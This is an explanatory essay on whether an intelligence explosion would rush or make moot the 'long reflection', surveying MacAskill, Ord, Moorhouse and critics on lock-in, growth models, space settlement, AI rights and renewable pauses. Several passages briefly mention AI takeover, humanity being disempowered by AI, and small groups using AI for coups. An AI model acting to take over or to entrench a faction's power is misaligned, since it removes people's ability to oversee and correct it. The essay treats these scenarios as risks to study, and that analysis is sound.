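# Would an intelligence explosion rush the long reflection or make it moot?

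## The long reflection as first proposed, 2018 to 2022

The long reflection is a proposed period, safe from catastrophe, in which humanity works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps such as settling other galaxies. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord set out the idea between 2018 and 2022, mostly in interviews and two books for general readers. Both helped found effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, and give great weight to the very distant future.

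An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast growth in AI capability, driven at least partly by AI doing the research that improves AI. It could end in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in all domains. The explosion might cause lock-in before anyone has reflected much. Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or allocations of power become practically impossible to change for a very long time. The explosion might also produce minds that could reflect quickly. MacAskill and Ord had some of this in mind when they wrote their first versions of the proposal, though they expected more time than many AI researchers now do.

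### The case for waiting

MacAskill starts from past moral errors. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, he pointed to Aristotle, who spent his life on moral questions and was ahead of his time on many of them, but still defended slavery because it let some people have good things. If someone so able and committed could be so wrong, people today are probably making similarly serious mistakes without noticing. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, suggests that one may be the harm to billions of animals in the meat industry, which people have only recently begun to see as an injustice.

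MacAskill next addressed how to act when one might be wrong about ethics itself. He gave the example of a beer that is 99 per cent likely to be delicious and 1 per cent likely to be poisoned. No sensible person would drink it, because death is far more than a hundred times as bad as the beer is good. Yet in ethics, he argued, people tend to pick a favourite theory and act as if it were certain. He proposed that they instead judge each action by how good or bad it is under every moral view they find credible, weighting each view by how credible they find it. Someone who reasons this way will make sacrifices to get better moral information and to keep the ability to use it later.

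Economists call the second of these option value. The Global Priorities Institute's *GPI Research Agenda* (2019) gives the standard rule that an irreversible decision should wait if relevant information is on its way. It also notes that waiting is more complicated for a society than for a person, because a society that defers a decision for centuries hands it to other people, whose values may have drifted. Those people will know more, but they may not want what their ancestors would have wanted given the same facts.

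According to MacAskill, very little is lost by waiting if humanity or its successors may last for billions of years. Ten thousand years is one part in 100,000 of a billion years, which is equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life. He compared the wait with the time a person should spend thinking before committing to a career. In September 2018, on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, host Lucas Perry asked him about "astronomical waste", the value lost for every year in which the resources of the universe go unused. MacAskill answered that the Earth has perhaps half a billion to a billion years left and the stars about a hundred trillion, so even a million years is a short delay. The size of the future strengthens his case because the delay would take up only a small share of it, while a mistake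 could affect all the rest.

Waiting is worthwhile only if reflection improves moral beliefs. MacAskill acknowledged that it looks self-serving for a moral philosopher to conclude that moral philosophy is incredibly important, but he thought the conclusion follows for anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously and believes the subject can make at least some progress. He also thought the proposal had political appeal, because people whose different values prevent them from agreeing on the best future might still agree on a period for working out what it is.

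### How long, and what has to come first

MacAskill, Ord and their colleagues suggested durations that differ by a factor of thousands. In January 2018 MacAskill imagined 10 billion people working on the question for 10,000 years; by September he said "a million years or something". The Global Priorities Institute wrote of "perhaps tens of thousands of years". In *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), Ord guessed "centuries (or more)", and longer for decisions about other galaxies, which would take millions of years to reach anyway. MacAskill wrote "many centuries" in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

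None of these figures is based on an estimate of how fast moral inquiry progresses. Ord said the necessary length was unclear, and MacAskill reasoned from how much delay would be acceptable given a very long future. The figures therefore describe how much time could be set aside for the reflection, which might need much less.

Ord placed the long reflection second in a sequence of three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse is close to zero and stays there. The long reflection follows, and then humanity achieves its potential. The order matters because even a small risk accumulates over a long period. At a steady 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per century, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten thousand years, and almost no chance of avoiding it for a million. *What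 is existential security* reproduces Ord's calculation that if the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth each century, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is above 90 per cent. A constant risk would also work if it were small enough.

Ord allowed that some ethical questions might prove even more urgent than security, in which case people should work on them alongside it. He thought humanity could act before it had finished reflecting, but that it needed to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of its aim before each bold and possibly irreversible action. His working rule was to minimise lock-in, for instance by requiring a large supermajority for choices that would close off many others.

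MacAskill was vaguer about what people would do during the long reflection, and said he would like to see more work on it. He listed changes that look good on almost any moral view: higher intelligence, better empirical knowledge, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. He accepted that some disputes might never be resolved. In that case the answer could be a compromise, since "the universe is a big place", with one part of civilisation pursuing art and ordinary flourishing and another pursuing pure bliss.

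### What AI was supposed to do

The proposal included very advanced AI from the beginning. The society that MacAskill described in January 2018 had "vast intelligence compared to what we have now" and far greater technological power. In the September interview, he said how he thought that society should use both, and drew a distinction that recurs in later arguments.

MacAskill separated three problems. The first is getting an AI system to do what its user wants, such as cleaning a room without putting the cat in the bin. The second is working out what a whole society wants, given that people's preferences conflict. The third is finding out what is actually right, which surveying preferences cannot settle. He pointed out that a few centuries ago, in many places, asking what society wanted would have meant asking what white men wanted. If engineers solved the first problem and obedient AIs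 ran the economy, someone could instruct the AIs to find out what is right and do it. MacAskill is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths to find, but he still called this "quite a reckless thing to do" because it would give up humanity's options.

He told the Future of Life Institute that he would instead have AI systems do moral philosophy as advisers. They would supply arguments and perhaps create new kinds of experience that bear on moral questions, while humans would still judge what is right and wrong. He was willing to let artificial agents gradually take over decisions, perhaps over a very long time.

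The caution makes sense given another of his beliefs, that small moral differences can have enormous consequences once technology removes the usual constraints. For example, one version of utilitarianism aims to satisfy preferences and another aims at good experiences. Today they recommend much the same policies, since people want roughly what makes their lives go well. But a civilisation able to arrange matter however it liked might build a very different world depending on which version it followed. An AI that was nearly right about ethics could therefore lose most of the value at stake, and nobody would be able to correct it.

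When asked for the odds, MacAskill said it was "very unlikely" that events would follow his plan, because it needed careful coordination among many nations and billions of people. He most feared that a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) could leave the long-run future to the idiosyncratic preferences of a few people. He thought such a leap relatively unlikely, and was somewhat more hopeful about development spread over many decades. He still wanted to aim for the ideal because he thought the best possible future was so much better than a merely excellent one.

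By 2022, the danger from AI had become a larger part of MacAskill's account. *What We Owe the Future* describes the long reflection, now explicitly as "an ideal", and explains how AI could make it impossible. Software can be copied with high fidelity and does not age, so an AGI that shared a ruler's goals could go on enforcing them for as long as civilisation lasts. He advised making as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in, which implies that lock-in might come before the long reflection.

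### Objections and replies

Critics soon objected to putting security before reflection. They argued that bringing existential risk close to zero would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and the enhancement of human minds. The reflection was meant to inform those decisions, but humanity would have to make them before it started. The EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* credits this objection to a 2020 post by Felix Stocker and to the economist Robin Hanson's "'Long Reflection' Is Crazy Bad Idea" (2021).

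Ord partly anticipated this difficulty. In passages quoted by MichaelA, Ord grants that guarding against catastrophe means locking in some constraints, and suggests making them very hard to overturn but not permanent, as constitutions do. MacAskill calls the same difficulty the "lock-in paradox", because some institutions and ideas have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Ord's suggestion is reasonable, but it leaves open which constraints would be enough and who would have the power to enforce them.

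Hanson pressed the second point in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of MacAskill's book on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued that any authority strong enough to hold back competition between nations while humanity deliberates is also strong enough to impose its own values permanently, and he complained that MacAskill had not considered this risk. He also doubted that expert deliberation had done much to change values in the past. But he was sceptical of AI-driven lock-in too, because firms, cities and nations can outlive any person and still change their values, and because old software rots. If he is right about both the authority and lock-in, the reflection is more dangerous and less urgent.

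A reader of MichaelA's collection objected that only a totalitarian world government could stop everyone from acting early. MichaelA replied that the reflection would require preventing only actions that might be major, irreversible mistakes, and that humanity would probably have learned how to prevent them by the time it reached existential security. He did not think anyone had a detailed answer, though.

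Another criticism is that the long reflection would mean stagnation. Aldred (2024) lists a 2022 post by Larks, "The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation", among the criticisms in *Long Reflection Reading List*. Ord writes that "life and progress in most areas would not be put on hold". He had in mind something like the Renaissance, with intellectual projects in many fields running for centuries. This answers the criticism better for art, science and ordinary prosperity than for ambitions in space or technologies that could shift the balance of power, which would have to wait.

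In an essay that predates Ord's book, on priorities for people chiefly concerned with preventing suffering, Lukas Gloor criticized the option value argument for preventing extinction. According to that argument, we should prevent extinction now and leave the ethics to our descendants, who can decide not to settle space, or to do so with great care, if they conclude that avoiding suffering matters most. Gloor replied, in a passage MichaelA quotes at length, that this protects people only in the futures where they least need it. If thoughtful, modest and altruistic people control the future, most of the terrible outcomes are already ruled out. He expects most suffering to come from futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control.

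Gloor still thought option value raised the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", though not overwhelmingly. Some danger would remain even after a careful reflection, and later generations may learn things that change how the risks look. His objection leaves the reflection itself desirable and concerns the odds of reaching it, which MacAskill had himself put low.

### What "rush" and "moot" mean

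Readers of *The Precipice* soon raised the problem that AI posed for the long reflection. In *AMA Toby Ord*, a 2020 question thread on the EA Forum, one reader asked whether humanity might have to lock in certain things before it had the chance to reflect. For instance, avoiding disastrously misaligned AI might require choices that are hard to reverse, and so some idea in advance of what to value. Another reader did not see how a long reflection could fit with AGI that shared human aims. Such a system would leave little need for human reflection and would speed up whatever remained, so the process would not be long. The reader also concluded that most of the thinking about values would have to be finished before the AGI was built.

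An intelligence explosion would *rush* the long reflection if binding choices came before the reflection could finish. It could make the reflection *moot* in two ways. Some person, government or AI might already have locked in the outcome, leaving nothing to decide. Or AI might reflect so fast that no long period was needed, though the questions would still be open.

These outcomes can combine. A rushed choice leads to lock-in if it is permanent, but if it turns out to be reversible, reflection resumes with fewer options. Fast AI reflection could prevent lock-in if, before anyone made binding choices, it reached conclusions that people had good reason to accept. Under the original proposal, people would have had thousands of years to check an AI's moral arguments before acting on them.

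## March 2025: the argument that binding choices will come first

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI could force humanity to make a series of important, hard-to-reverse decisions within a few years. Fin Moorhouse is a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI.

The paper does not mention the long reflection in its text or footnotes, and it cites Ord's *The Precipice* only for its definition of existential risk. Reading the paper as an argument about the long reflection is therefore an inference, though it seems a fairly safe one. According to the paper, by default "we simply won't have time for extended deliberation", and extended deliberation is what MacAskill had proposed seven years earlier.

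### A century of progress in a decade

The argument starts from research effort, the total amount of thinking that goes into science and technology. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. On early-2025 trends, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold. This growth hardly affects the total while AI contributes little, but once AI matches human researchers, the total grows nearly as fast as AI research effort.

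To estimate what this would do to technology, they use a standard equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of technology, *A* is its level, *S* is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some work. The term with β slows progress as researchers use up the easier discoveries. MacAskill and Moorhouse take λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 from estimates by Bloom and colleagues for 1930 to 2015. With research effort growing 4 per cent a year, technology then improves 1.25 per cent a year. A "century" of progress is a hundred years at that rate.

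Fitting the century into ten years means improving technology ten times as fast. Since λ is 0.75, research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at the start. It would then have to grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up the pace as discoveries got harder, which multiplies it by about another 29 over the decade. Together, the two increases raise effort about 620-fold, hence the paper's figure of "600 or more". Without the initial jump, effort would have to roughly double every year, growing about a thousandfold over the decade.

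Their conservative case easily exceeds this. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing for lack of power, that AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvements, and that other trends have slowed by about 30 per cent. Once AI research effort matches human effort, it still grows fivefold each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. In the model, that growth produces more than 300 years of progress.

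The obvious weakness is that research also needs laboratories, equipment and slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement about tenfold, to 10,000-fold, which still leaves the conservative case a thousand times above it. (At one point they give the low end of their projections as ten-billion-fold, but fivefold annual growth gives ten million, and the argument works with the smaller number.)

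MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a less favourable model in a footnote, crediting the idea to the economist Phil Trammell. In this model, researchers run out of work they can do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must happen one after another, so progress rises only with the logarithm of effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort brings annual growth to 19.6 per cent, above the 15 per cent needed for a tenfold speed-up. They concede that this margin is uncomfortably small, especially since the model leaves out the growing difficulty of discoveries. Growth also reaches 19.6 per cent only at the end of the decade. If effort rises fivefold each year, the same formula gives average growth of about 10.5 per cent, or roughly seventy years of progress in ten.

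So the headline figure depends a good deal on how far thinking can substitute for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought a century of progress in a decade was more likely than not, with the decade starting soon after AI matches human researchers rather than in 2025. For the long reflection, the difference between seventy and three hundred years of progress matters less than it might seem, because either would bring powerful new technologies long before people had spent centuries deliberating.

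### Awake for 100 minutes a day

If every process sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect technology to speed up while people go on thinking, talking and learning at their usual pace. Institutions also keep to fixed schedules. For example, the US drug regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory meeting, and it held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

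They imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening over the same hundred years, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have about a tenth of the usual time to understand and respond to each development. In another version, history runs ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

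MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers would help. But as long as humans make the final decisions, they still have to understand the advice and trust it enough to act.

### Choices that would settle values or power

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a grand challenge if how it is handled significantly affects the value of present and future life. In a footnote, they set the threshold for a significant effect at a thousandth of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together. Some grand challenges, such as engineered pandemics and AI takeover, could end the long reflection by killing or disempowering the people who would do it. Others would leave people alive but settle who has power or which values guide the future.

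One such choice is which values to give AI systems. Companies write model specs, documents that set out how a model should behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if it is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that might be unconstitutional. The answer could last a long time, because a regime could save a loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with copies of it. It could also last without anyone intending it to. James Tillman, in an abstract listed in Forethought's *Our research*, warns that training data, company processes, user habits and public expectations could carry today's provisional rules over into much more capable models.

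AI could also make promises unbreakable. Two countries might build a treaty into their automated armies and remain bound by it even after both came to regret it. A single country might irrevocably commit itself to retaliate against an attack, even if doing so would badly harm it. States might also set up a world government to manage the dangers of rapid progress, or one country might become powerful enough to act as a world government. Such a government's constitution could last for an extremely long time because no rival states would put pressure on it. This strengthens the earlier objection that humanity would have to make large, irreversible decisions to become safe enough to reflect.

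The status of digital minds is hard in a different way, because nobody knows which AI systems, if any, are conscious. Owners would have a financial incentive to train AIs to prefer servitude or to deny having feelings, whether or not they have them. But giving every running copy of an AI a vote would hand most political power to whichever AIs copied themselves fastest. Society could make a serious mistake by granting AIs too few rights or too many, and it may have to write the first laws before it understands the question.

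MacAskill and Moorhouse depart most from the original picture on space. Ord thought decisions about other galaxies could wait especially long because of the travel time. But the launch is the binding decision, because nobody can overtake a probe already travelling at nearly the speed of light. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending 10 billion one-kilogram probes, about one for each reachable galaxy, at 99 per cent of light speed would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, whoever arrives first could keep them indefinitely.

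A head start may be less decisive closer to Earth. In another abstract that Forethought lists, Jordan Stone, Avi Parrack and Moorhouse estimate about an 85 per cent chance that growth in space gives the first mover a large but recoverable lead, and about a 5 per cent chance that it enables a decisive advantage over everyone else.

### Which choices can wait for superintelligence

One might reply that the only problem people need to solve in advance is getting superintelligence to do what they want. If that fails, the AI takes over and the other challenges no longer matter. If it succeeds, people can ask the AI to deal with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. They see little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. They also expect nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping human preferences to arrive late in the explosion, so most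 preparation for those can wait.

Preventing seizures of power cannot wait for superintelligence, because a small group might take over a country or an AI company using AI that was far less capable but still useful for a coup. A later, wiser AI might know how to restore the balance of power, but the group would control it and would have no reason to ask it how.

In other cases, the chance to influence a problem comes before the problem does. States are already setting norms for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement had stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties and institutions take years to negotiate, and superintelligence might not speed that up much. Leaders also serve for years, so well before superintelligence exists, voters and company boards may have chosen the people who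 will direct it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "veil of ignorance" for the period in which nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. They argue that during this period, a country with a 20 per cent chance of winning and controlling everything should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources. The expected share is the same, but the first fifth is worth more to most people than the last. For instance, if value rises with the square root of resources, the guaranteed share is worth about 0.45 on a scale where everything is worth 1, and the gamble is worth only 0.2. A country that has already won no longer has this reason to share.

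This is less persuasive to a government or movement that values every additional star system as much as the first. It would be indifferent between the two, unless it also counted the losses from conflict. The deal also needs a way to hold the winner to its promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments would be very difficult to make, though AI might help.

Several of the early actions they recommend would keep options open. For example, they suggest an agreement not to send probes beyond the Solar System, at least temporarily or without widespread approval, so that society could use superintelligence to deliberate about space before settling it. People would need to reach that agreement quickly, but they could then take their time deciding how to use other galaxies. The argument therefore gives more reason to hurry to set up the conditions for reflection than to hurry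 to reach its conclusions.

### How early choices could last

A hurried choice does less harm if later generations can undo it. MacAskill took up this issue in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (August 2025). He prefers a definition of lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which the long-run outcome for some feature of society is notably uncertain before a certain moment and much less uncertain after it. This is broader than the usual meaning because it includes cases where people with power could change course but never do.

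Values have changed throughout history partly because rulers die, their successors want different things, and nobody can fully control how an institution will behave later. MacAskill warned in 2022 that AGI could remove these limits, and he now describes how. A dominant power could train an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and army, and store copies in several places. The power could then periodically reload the original to check that newer versions had kept the same goals. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

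Other technologies could have similar effects. Leaders might live indefinitely or copy themselves, as Stalin might have done if he could have uploaded his mind. People could design AIs, and perhaps eventually their own children, to share their values. A zealot could edit his own mind so that no evidence would shake his faith. The usual causes of upheaval might also fade as inventors ran out of major new technologies or one country came to dominate the rest.

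Reloading the original AGI addresses one of Hanson's doubts about lock-in, that old software rots, but competition is harder to dismiss. A reader of MacAskill's summary, Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, asked whether immortal institutions with conflicting values would keep fighting and evolving, much as life on Earth has. MacAskill's case for a lasting balance among rivals depends on defence staying easier than attack even with the most advanced technology. He calls this plausible for widely separated star systems, but nobody has tested it.

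He also argues that lock-in could begin before the technology for permanent control exists. A government that can secure its power for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The last chance to prevent lock-in could therefore pass while the regime still looks temporary.

In his summary, MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. He also expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. Both figures are judgements rather than results from a model. On the second estimate, about two-thirds of the variance would remain on average, so he does not expect this century to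 settle everything.

### Deals that reflection would spoil

Moorhouse went further in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, arguing that waiting can destroy opportunities as well as preserve them. In a March 2026 summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, he compared such deals to house insurance, which nobody can buy after lightning strikes.

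The power-sharing deal between rivals is one example. Moorhouse adds that people who mind risk less could insure others against uncertainty about how rich society will become. He also suggests trades over moral uncertainty. A party that cares much more about having resources if a particular moral view is right could give up some influence in other cases in exchange for more in that one. A trusted AI might later judge which view was right. These trades have to be made before the reflection, while the answer is still uncertain, but nobody could settle them unless the reflection took place.

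Moorhouse finds the case for allowing some early deals fairly compelling, but he finds the downsides "fairly scary" because people could sign away enormous future resources before they were wise enough. He would require people to show that they understood the terms, cap the share of future resources they could stake, and provide ways to void deals that were clearly misconceived from the start. One reader replied that certain agents would not need to sign anything in advance, because after thinking it over they would honor the deals they would have made. That would be better if it worked, but it depends on the winners being that kind of agent.

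### How soon and how fast

The trend figures in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* date from early 2025, and its growth model applies only after AI matches human researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought AI would likely reach that point within two decades, and possibly well within one. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill cites a Metaculus forecast of a 77 per cent chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition of AGI.

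The start of an intelligence explosion might be hard to recognise, because each advance could look modest by itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest agreeing beforehand on a sign that it has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. They think there is a roughly even chance that AI could improve its own software at an accelerating pace, though their conservative case does not depend on it.

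Theoretical work gives some reasons to expect less than the most explosive scenarios. In an abstract on Forethought's research page, Ord argues that growth heading towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, because the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink towards zero. He still thinks growth could be faster than exponential. In another abstract there, Tom Davidson expects shortages of training data to slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

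A later or slower explosion would give governments time to negotiate treaties and perhaps replace some bad leaders. But even if AI took the full two decades to match human researchers, that would be a short time for the long reflection, which Ord thought might need centuries, unless people agreed to postpone irreversible choices.

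## October 2025 to mid-2026: the argument that AI can shorten the reflection

MacAskill and Ord first described the long reflection as lasting anywhere from centuries to a million years. Others later began to think in terms of the amount of reflection rather than calendar time. Aldred's 2024 reading list mentions unpublished discussions of a reflection that might last only weeks, because many very fast AIs would do most of the thinking. If that were possible, an intelligence explosion that forced people to make choices early could also provide the AIs to think those choices through.

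### Viatopia and deep reflection

MacAskill (2026), in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, proposes that society aim for viatopia, an intermediate state that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future is. The long reflection would be one form of viatopia, but he thinks it unwise to assume that viatopia must last long. He writes in a footnote that because superintelligence could do so much thinking, the reflection "might not need to last very long in calendar time".

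More precisely, a society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least 50 per cent of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. The expected value averages over possible futures, using the probabilities that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would give them. A society with a 50 per cent chance of a best feasible outcome and a 50 per cent chance of a future with no value would just qualify, so this is a generous reading of "on track". The 50 per cent threshold applies to a society's prospects and is separate from MacAskill's standard for a near-best future. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, he described such a future as at least 90 per cent as good as what we could have.

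MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and deliberation in which better arguments win over time. David Mathers, a reader of the essay, asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's reason is that some things are useful whatever one's goals, as a good education is for a teenager with no career in mind. This reasoning works well for wealth and safety but less well for the distribution of power, where people who agree that society should keep its options open still disagree about how to do so. MacAskill wants power to be widely distributed, but he acknowledged in the interview that many people who worry about existential risk would concentrate it to get through the dangerous period.

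Other writers prefer the term "deep reflection", which does not specify a length. In *Viatopia and Buy-In*, Jordan Arel (2025) defined it as a comprehensive examination of the crucial considerations to find a strategy for the best achievable future. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, Arel added that society must also be likely to act on what it has learned. In Arel's view, viatopia comes first and should lead to deep reflection.

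The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog defended the idea in *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), arguing that AI-assisted reflection might eventually make much more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. The essay illustrates the stakes with an example from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare, while critical-level views add up how far each person's welfare is above or below some threshold. If the threshold is 2, a trillion lives with a welfare of 1 have a total value of one trillion under totalism and minus one trillion under the critical-level view. Filling galaxies with such lives would therefore be either very good or terrible, depending on which view is right.

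Bentham's Bulldog also argues that today's amount of reflection is unlikely to be exactly right, so anyone who doubts that more would improve big decisions should want less than we have now. This is a fair reason to think harder before settling space, but it doesn't show how much thinking would be enough or how quickly AIs could do it.

### How long AIs would take to do 10,000 years of thinking

As an illustration, take MacAskill's 2018 picture of 10 billion people reflecting for 10,000 years, which comes to 10^14 person-years. Suppose that 100,000 AIs start work on the same questions, each as able and as fast as a human expert, and that their number grows smoothly by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years they will have done

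$$10^5 \times \frac{g^t - 1}{\ln g}$$

person-years of thinking. At 25-fold growth, the early-2025 trend in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they pass 10^14 in about seven years. At the paper's conservative rate of fivefold growth, they have done about 6 × 10^11 after ten years, or 0.6 per cent of the total, and they need a little over thirteen years to finish.

The starting number of AIs has little effect on how long the work takes. Starting with only 1,000 would add about 17 months in the fast case and just under three years in the slow case. Sustained growth matters much more. In the fast case, the workforce has to grow about three-billion-fold, to the equivalent of more than 300 trillion experts. About 96 per cent of the thinking happens in the final year, so a government that had to decide a year early would have only 4 per cent of it to draw on.

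The sum also treats person-years as interchangeable, but much of philosophy consists of objections to earlier arguments and replies to those objections. If the reflection requires 10,000 years of successive steps, only faster AIs would shorten it, not more of them. At 100 times human speed the steps would take 100 years, and at 1,000 times they would take 10. If people insisted on thinking through even 1 per cent of the steps at their own pace, that alone would take a century. MacAskill accepts that the process might need thousands of years if human decision-makers want to go through it all themselves. They could avoid the delay through handoff, the transfer of most high-stakes decisions to AI systems. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) recommends handoff once the systems are aligned and well tested.

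There is no good estimate of how much moral inquiry has to happen in sequence, and MacAskill did not base the 10,000-year figure on one.

By early 2026, AI had sped up some philosophy, though by far less than a factor of 100. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had used ChatGPT Pro to develop a theory in population ethics. He had the main idea but lacked the mathematical training to make it precise. The model could do much of that work for him, and once spent 70 minutes on a single request. He guessed that philosophers doing formal work could become two to four times as productive. At that rate, 10,000 years of work would still take at least 2,500. He found the same models much less useful on hard, loosely defined questions about the future of civilisation, where their output reminded him of a management consultant or a high school essay. Deep reflection would involve many questions of that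 kind. But MacAskill expected quick improvement, and answered "Six months" when the host, Rob Wiblin, told him his job seemed secure for another year.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI and philosophy, suggested in an online exchange with MacAskill that AI could speed up philosophy and strategy much more than science. Scientists may have to wait for experimental results, but philosophers seemingly would not. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's least favourable growth model, waiting for experiments slowed technology down. If that model is right about science and Dai is right about philosophy, moral inquiry would have a better chance of keeping up with technology. Dai offered his suggestion only as a plausible idea and was unsure what followed from it.

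A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* took the opposite view of morality. The reader argued that any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, so people need to check their conclusions by trying things, in ethics as much as anywhere else. For example, if each step is 95 per cent reliable and nobody corrects the errors, a twenty-step argument has only about a 36 per cent chance of being sound throughout. AIs could check one another's steps, but that would help less if they shared a mistaken intuition.

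The reader concluded that humanity should reflect while it expands into space, and should not delay expansion by much. The objection does not require going that far, because communities could try out different ways of living on Earth and abandon those that failed. But faster thinking could not shorten such trials. It takes decades to see how children raised under a new institution turn out, and if moral learning depends on evidence like that, even superintelligent advisers might have to wait for it.

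### Buying time a month at a time

Even seven years is too long if binding choices come sooner. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) suggested starting with a delay short enough to be politically feasible. As the intelligence explosion begins, the leading country could pause frontier AI development for one month, plausibly on its own and without losing its lead. Its leaders might then decide that they needed another month, and later a few more. They would make each decision with more information and better AI advice than anyone has today.

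MacAskill also imagines a constitutional convention. Once AI matched human ability and did what people intended, the leading country would invite representatives of every country to spend a month writing a constitution. They would have to decide who gets the resources of space and what rights AIs should have. If a month was too short, they could adopt a one-year constitution and negotiate again. The deliberation might take months or thousands of years, depending on how much time they turned out to need.

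He is much less keen on a pause now. In the 80,000 Hours interview he argued that a halt to new training runs would let less scrupulous developers catch up with the leaders while everyone kept stockpiling chips. If someone broke the pause, the intelligence explosion would be faster. A pause at about human level would come in the most dangerous period, when AIs could help with the work and researchers could study the last systems before the riskiest ones. He suggested that a panel including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and perhaps some sceptics, could declare that the explosion had started.

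MacAskill presents this as the benign counterpart of lock-in escape velocity. He adds that lock-in can deepen as it lengthens. A group might at first secure only its own position and later fix particular laws or values, without having planned to. If a regime secured power for ten years and each later term was twice as long as the last, ten terms would add up to more than 10,000 years. A one-month pause that doubled in length at every renewal would reach 10,000 years in total during its seventeenth term.

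But as Jacob Watts pointed out in a comment, the two processes have different causes. A ruler who wants power will keep wanting it, while the people who decide whether to extend a pause may change their minds. If each renewal had a 90 per cent chance, the chance of sixteen in a row would be about 19 per cent. MacAskill hopes that a little reflection would convince leaders that they needed much more. It might, but a month of lost revenue and reports of a rival catching up could also convince them to end the pause.

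Watts also worried that conventions of increasing length look a lot like gradual lock-in, first for a month and then for a year. Before the bootstrapping proposal, MacAskill had recommended a partial safeguard in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), which was to have major new laws and institutions expire unless reauthorised. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who thought that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, and Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat's founders began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill adds that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation, which would make sense if AIs could do centuries of thinking in one calendar year. But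 an expiry date gives little protection if the people who benefit from an arrangement also control its renewal.

Another reader, OscarD, argued that people who want AI to advance quickly may regard a renewable one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, so being open about a possible extension could reduce support for even the first month. OscarD did not recommend hiding that possibility. Doing so would probably make matters worse, because leaders who had promised to end the pause after a month would find it harder to extend.

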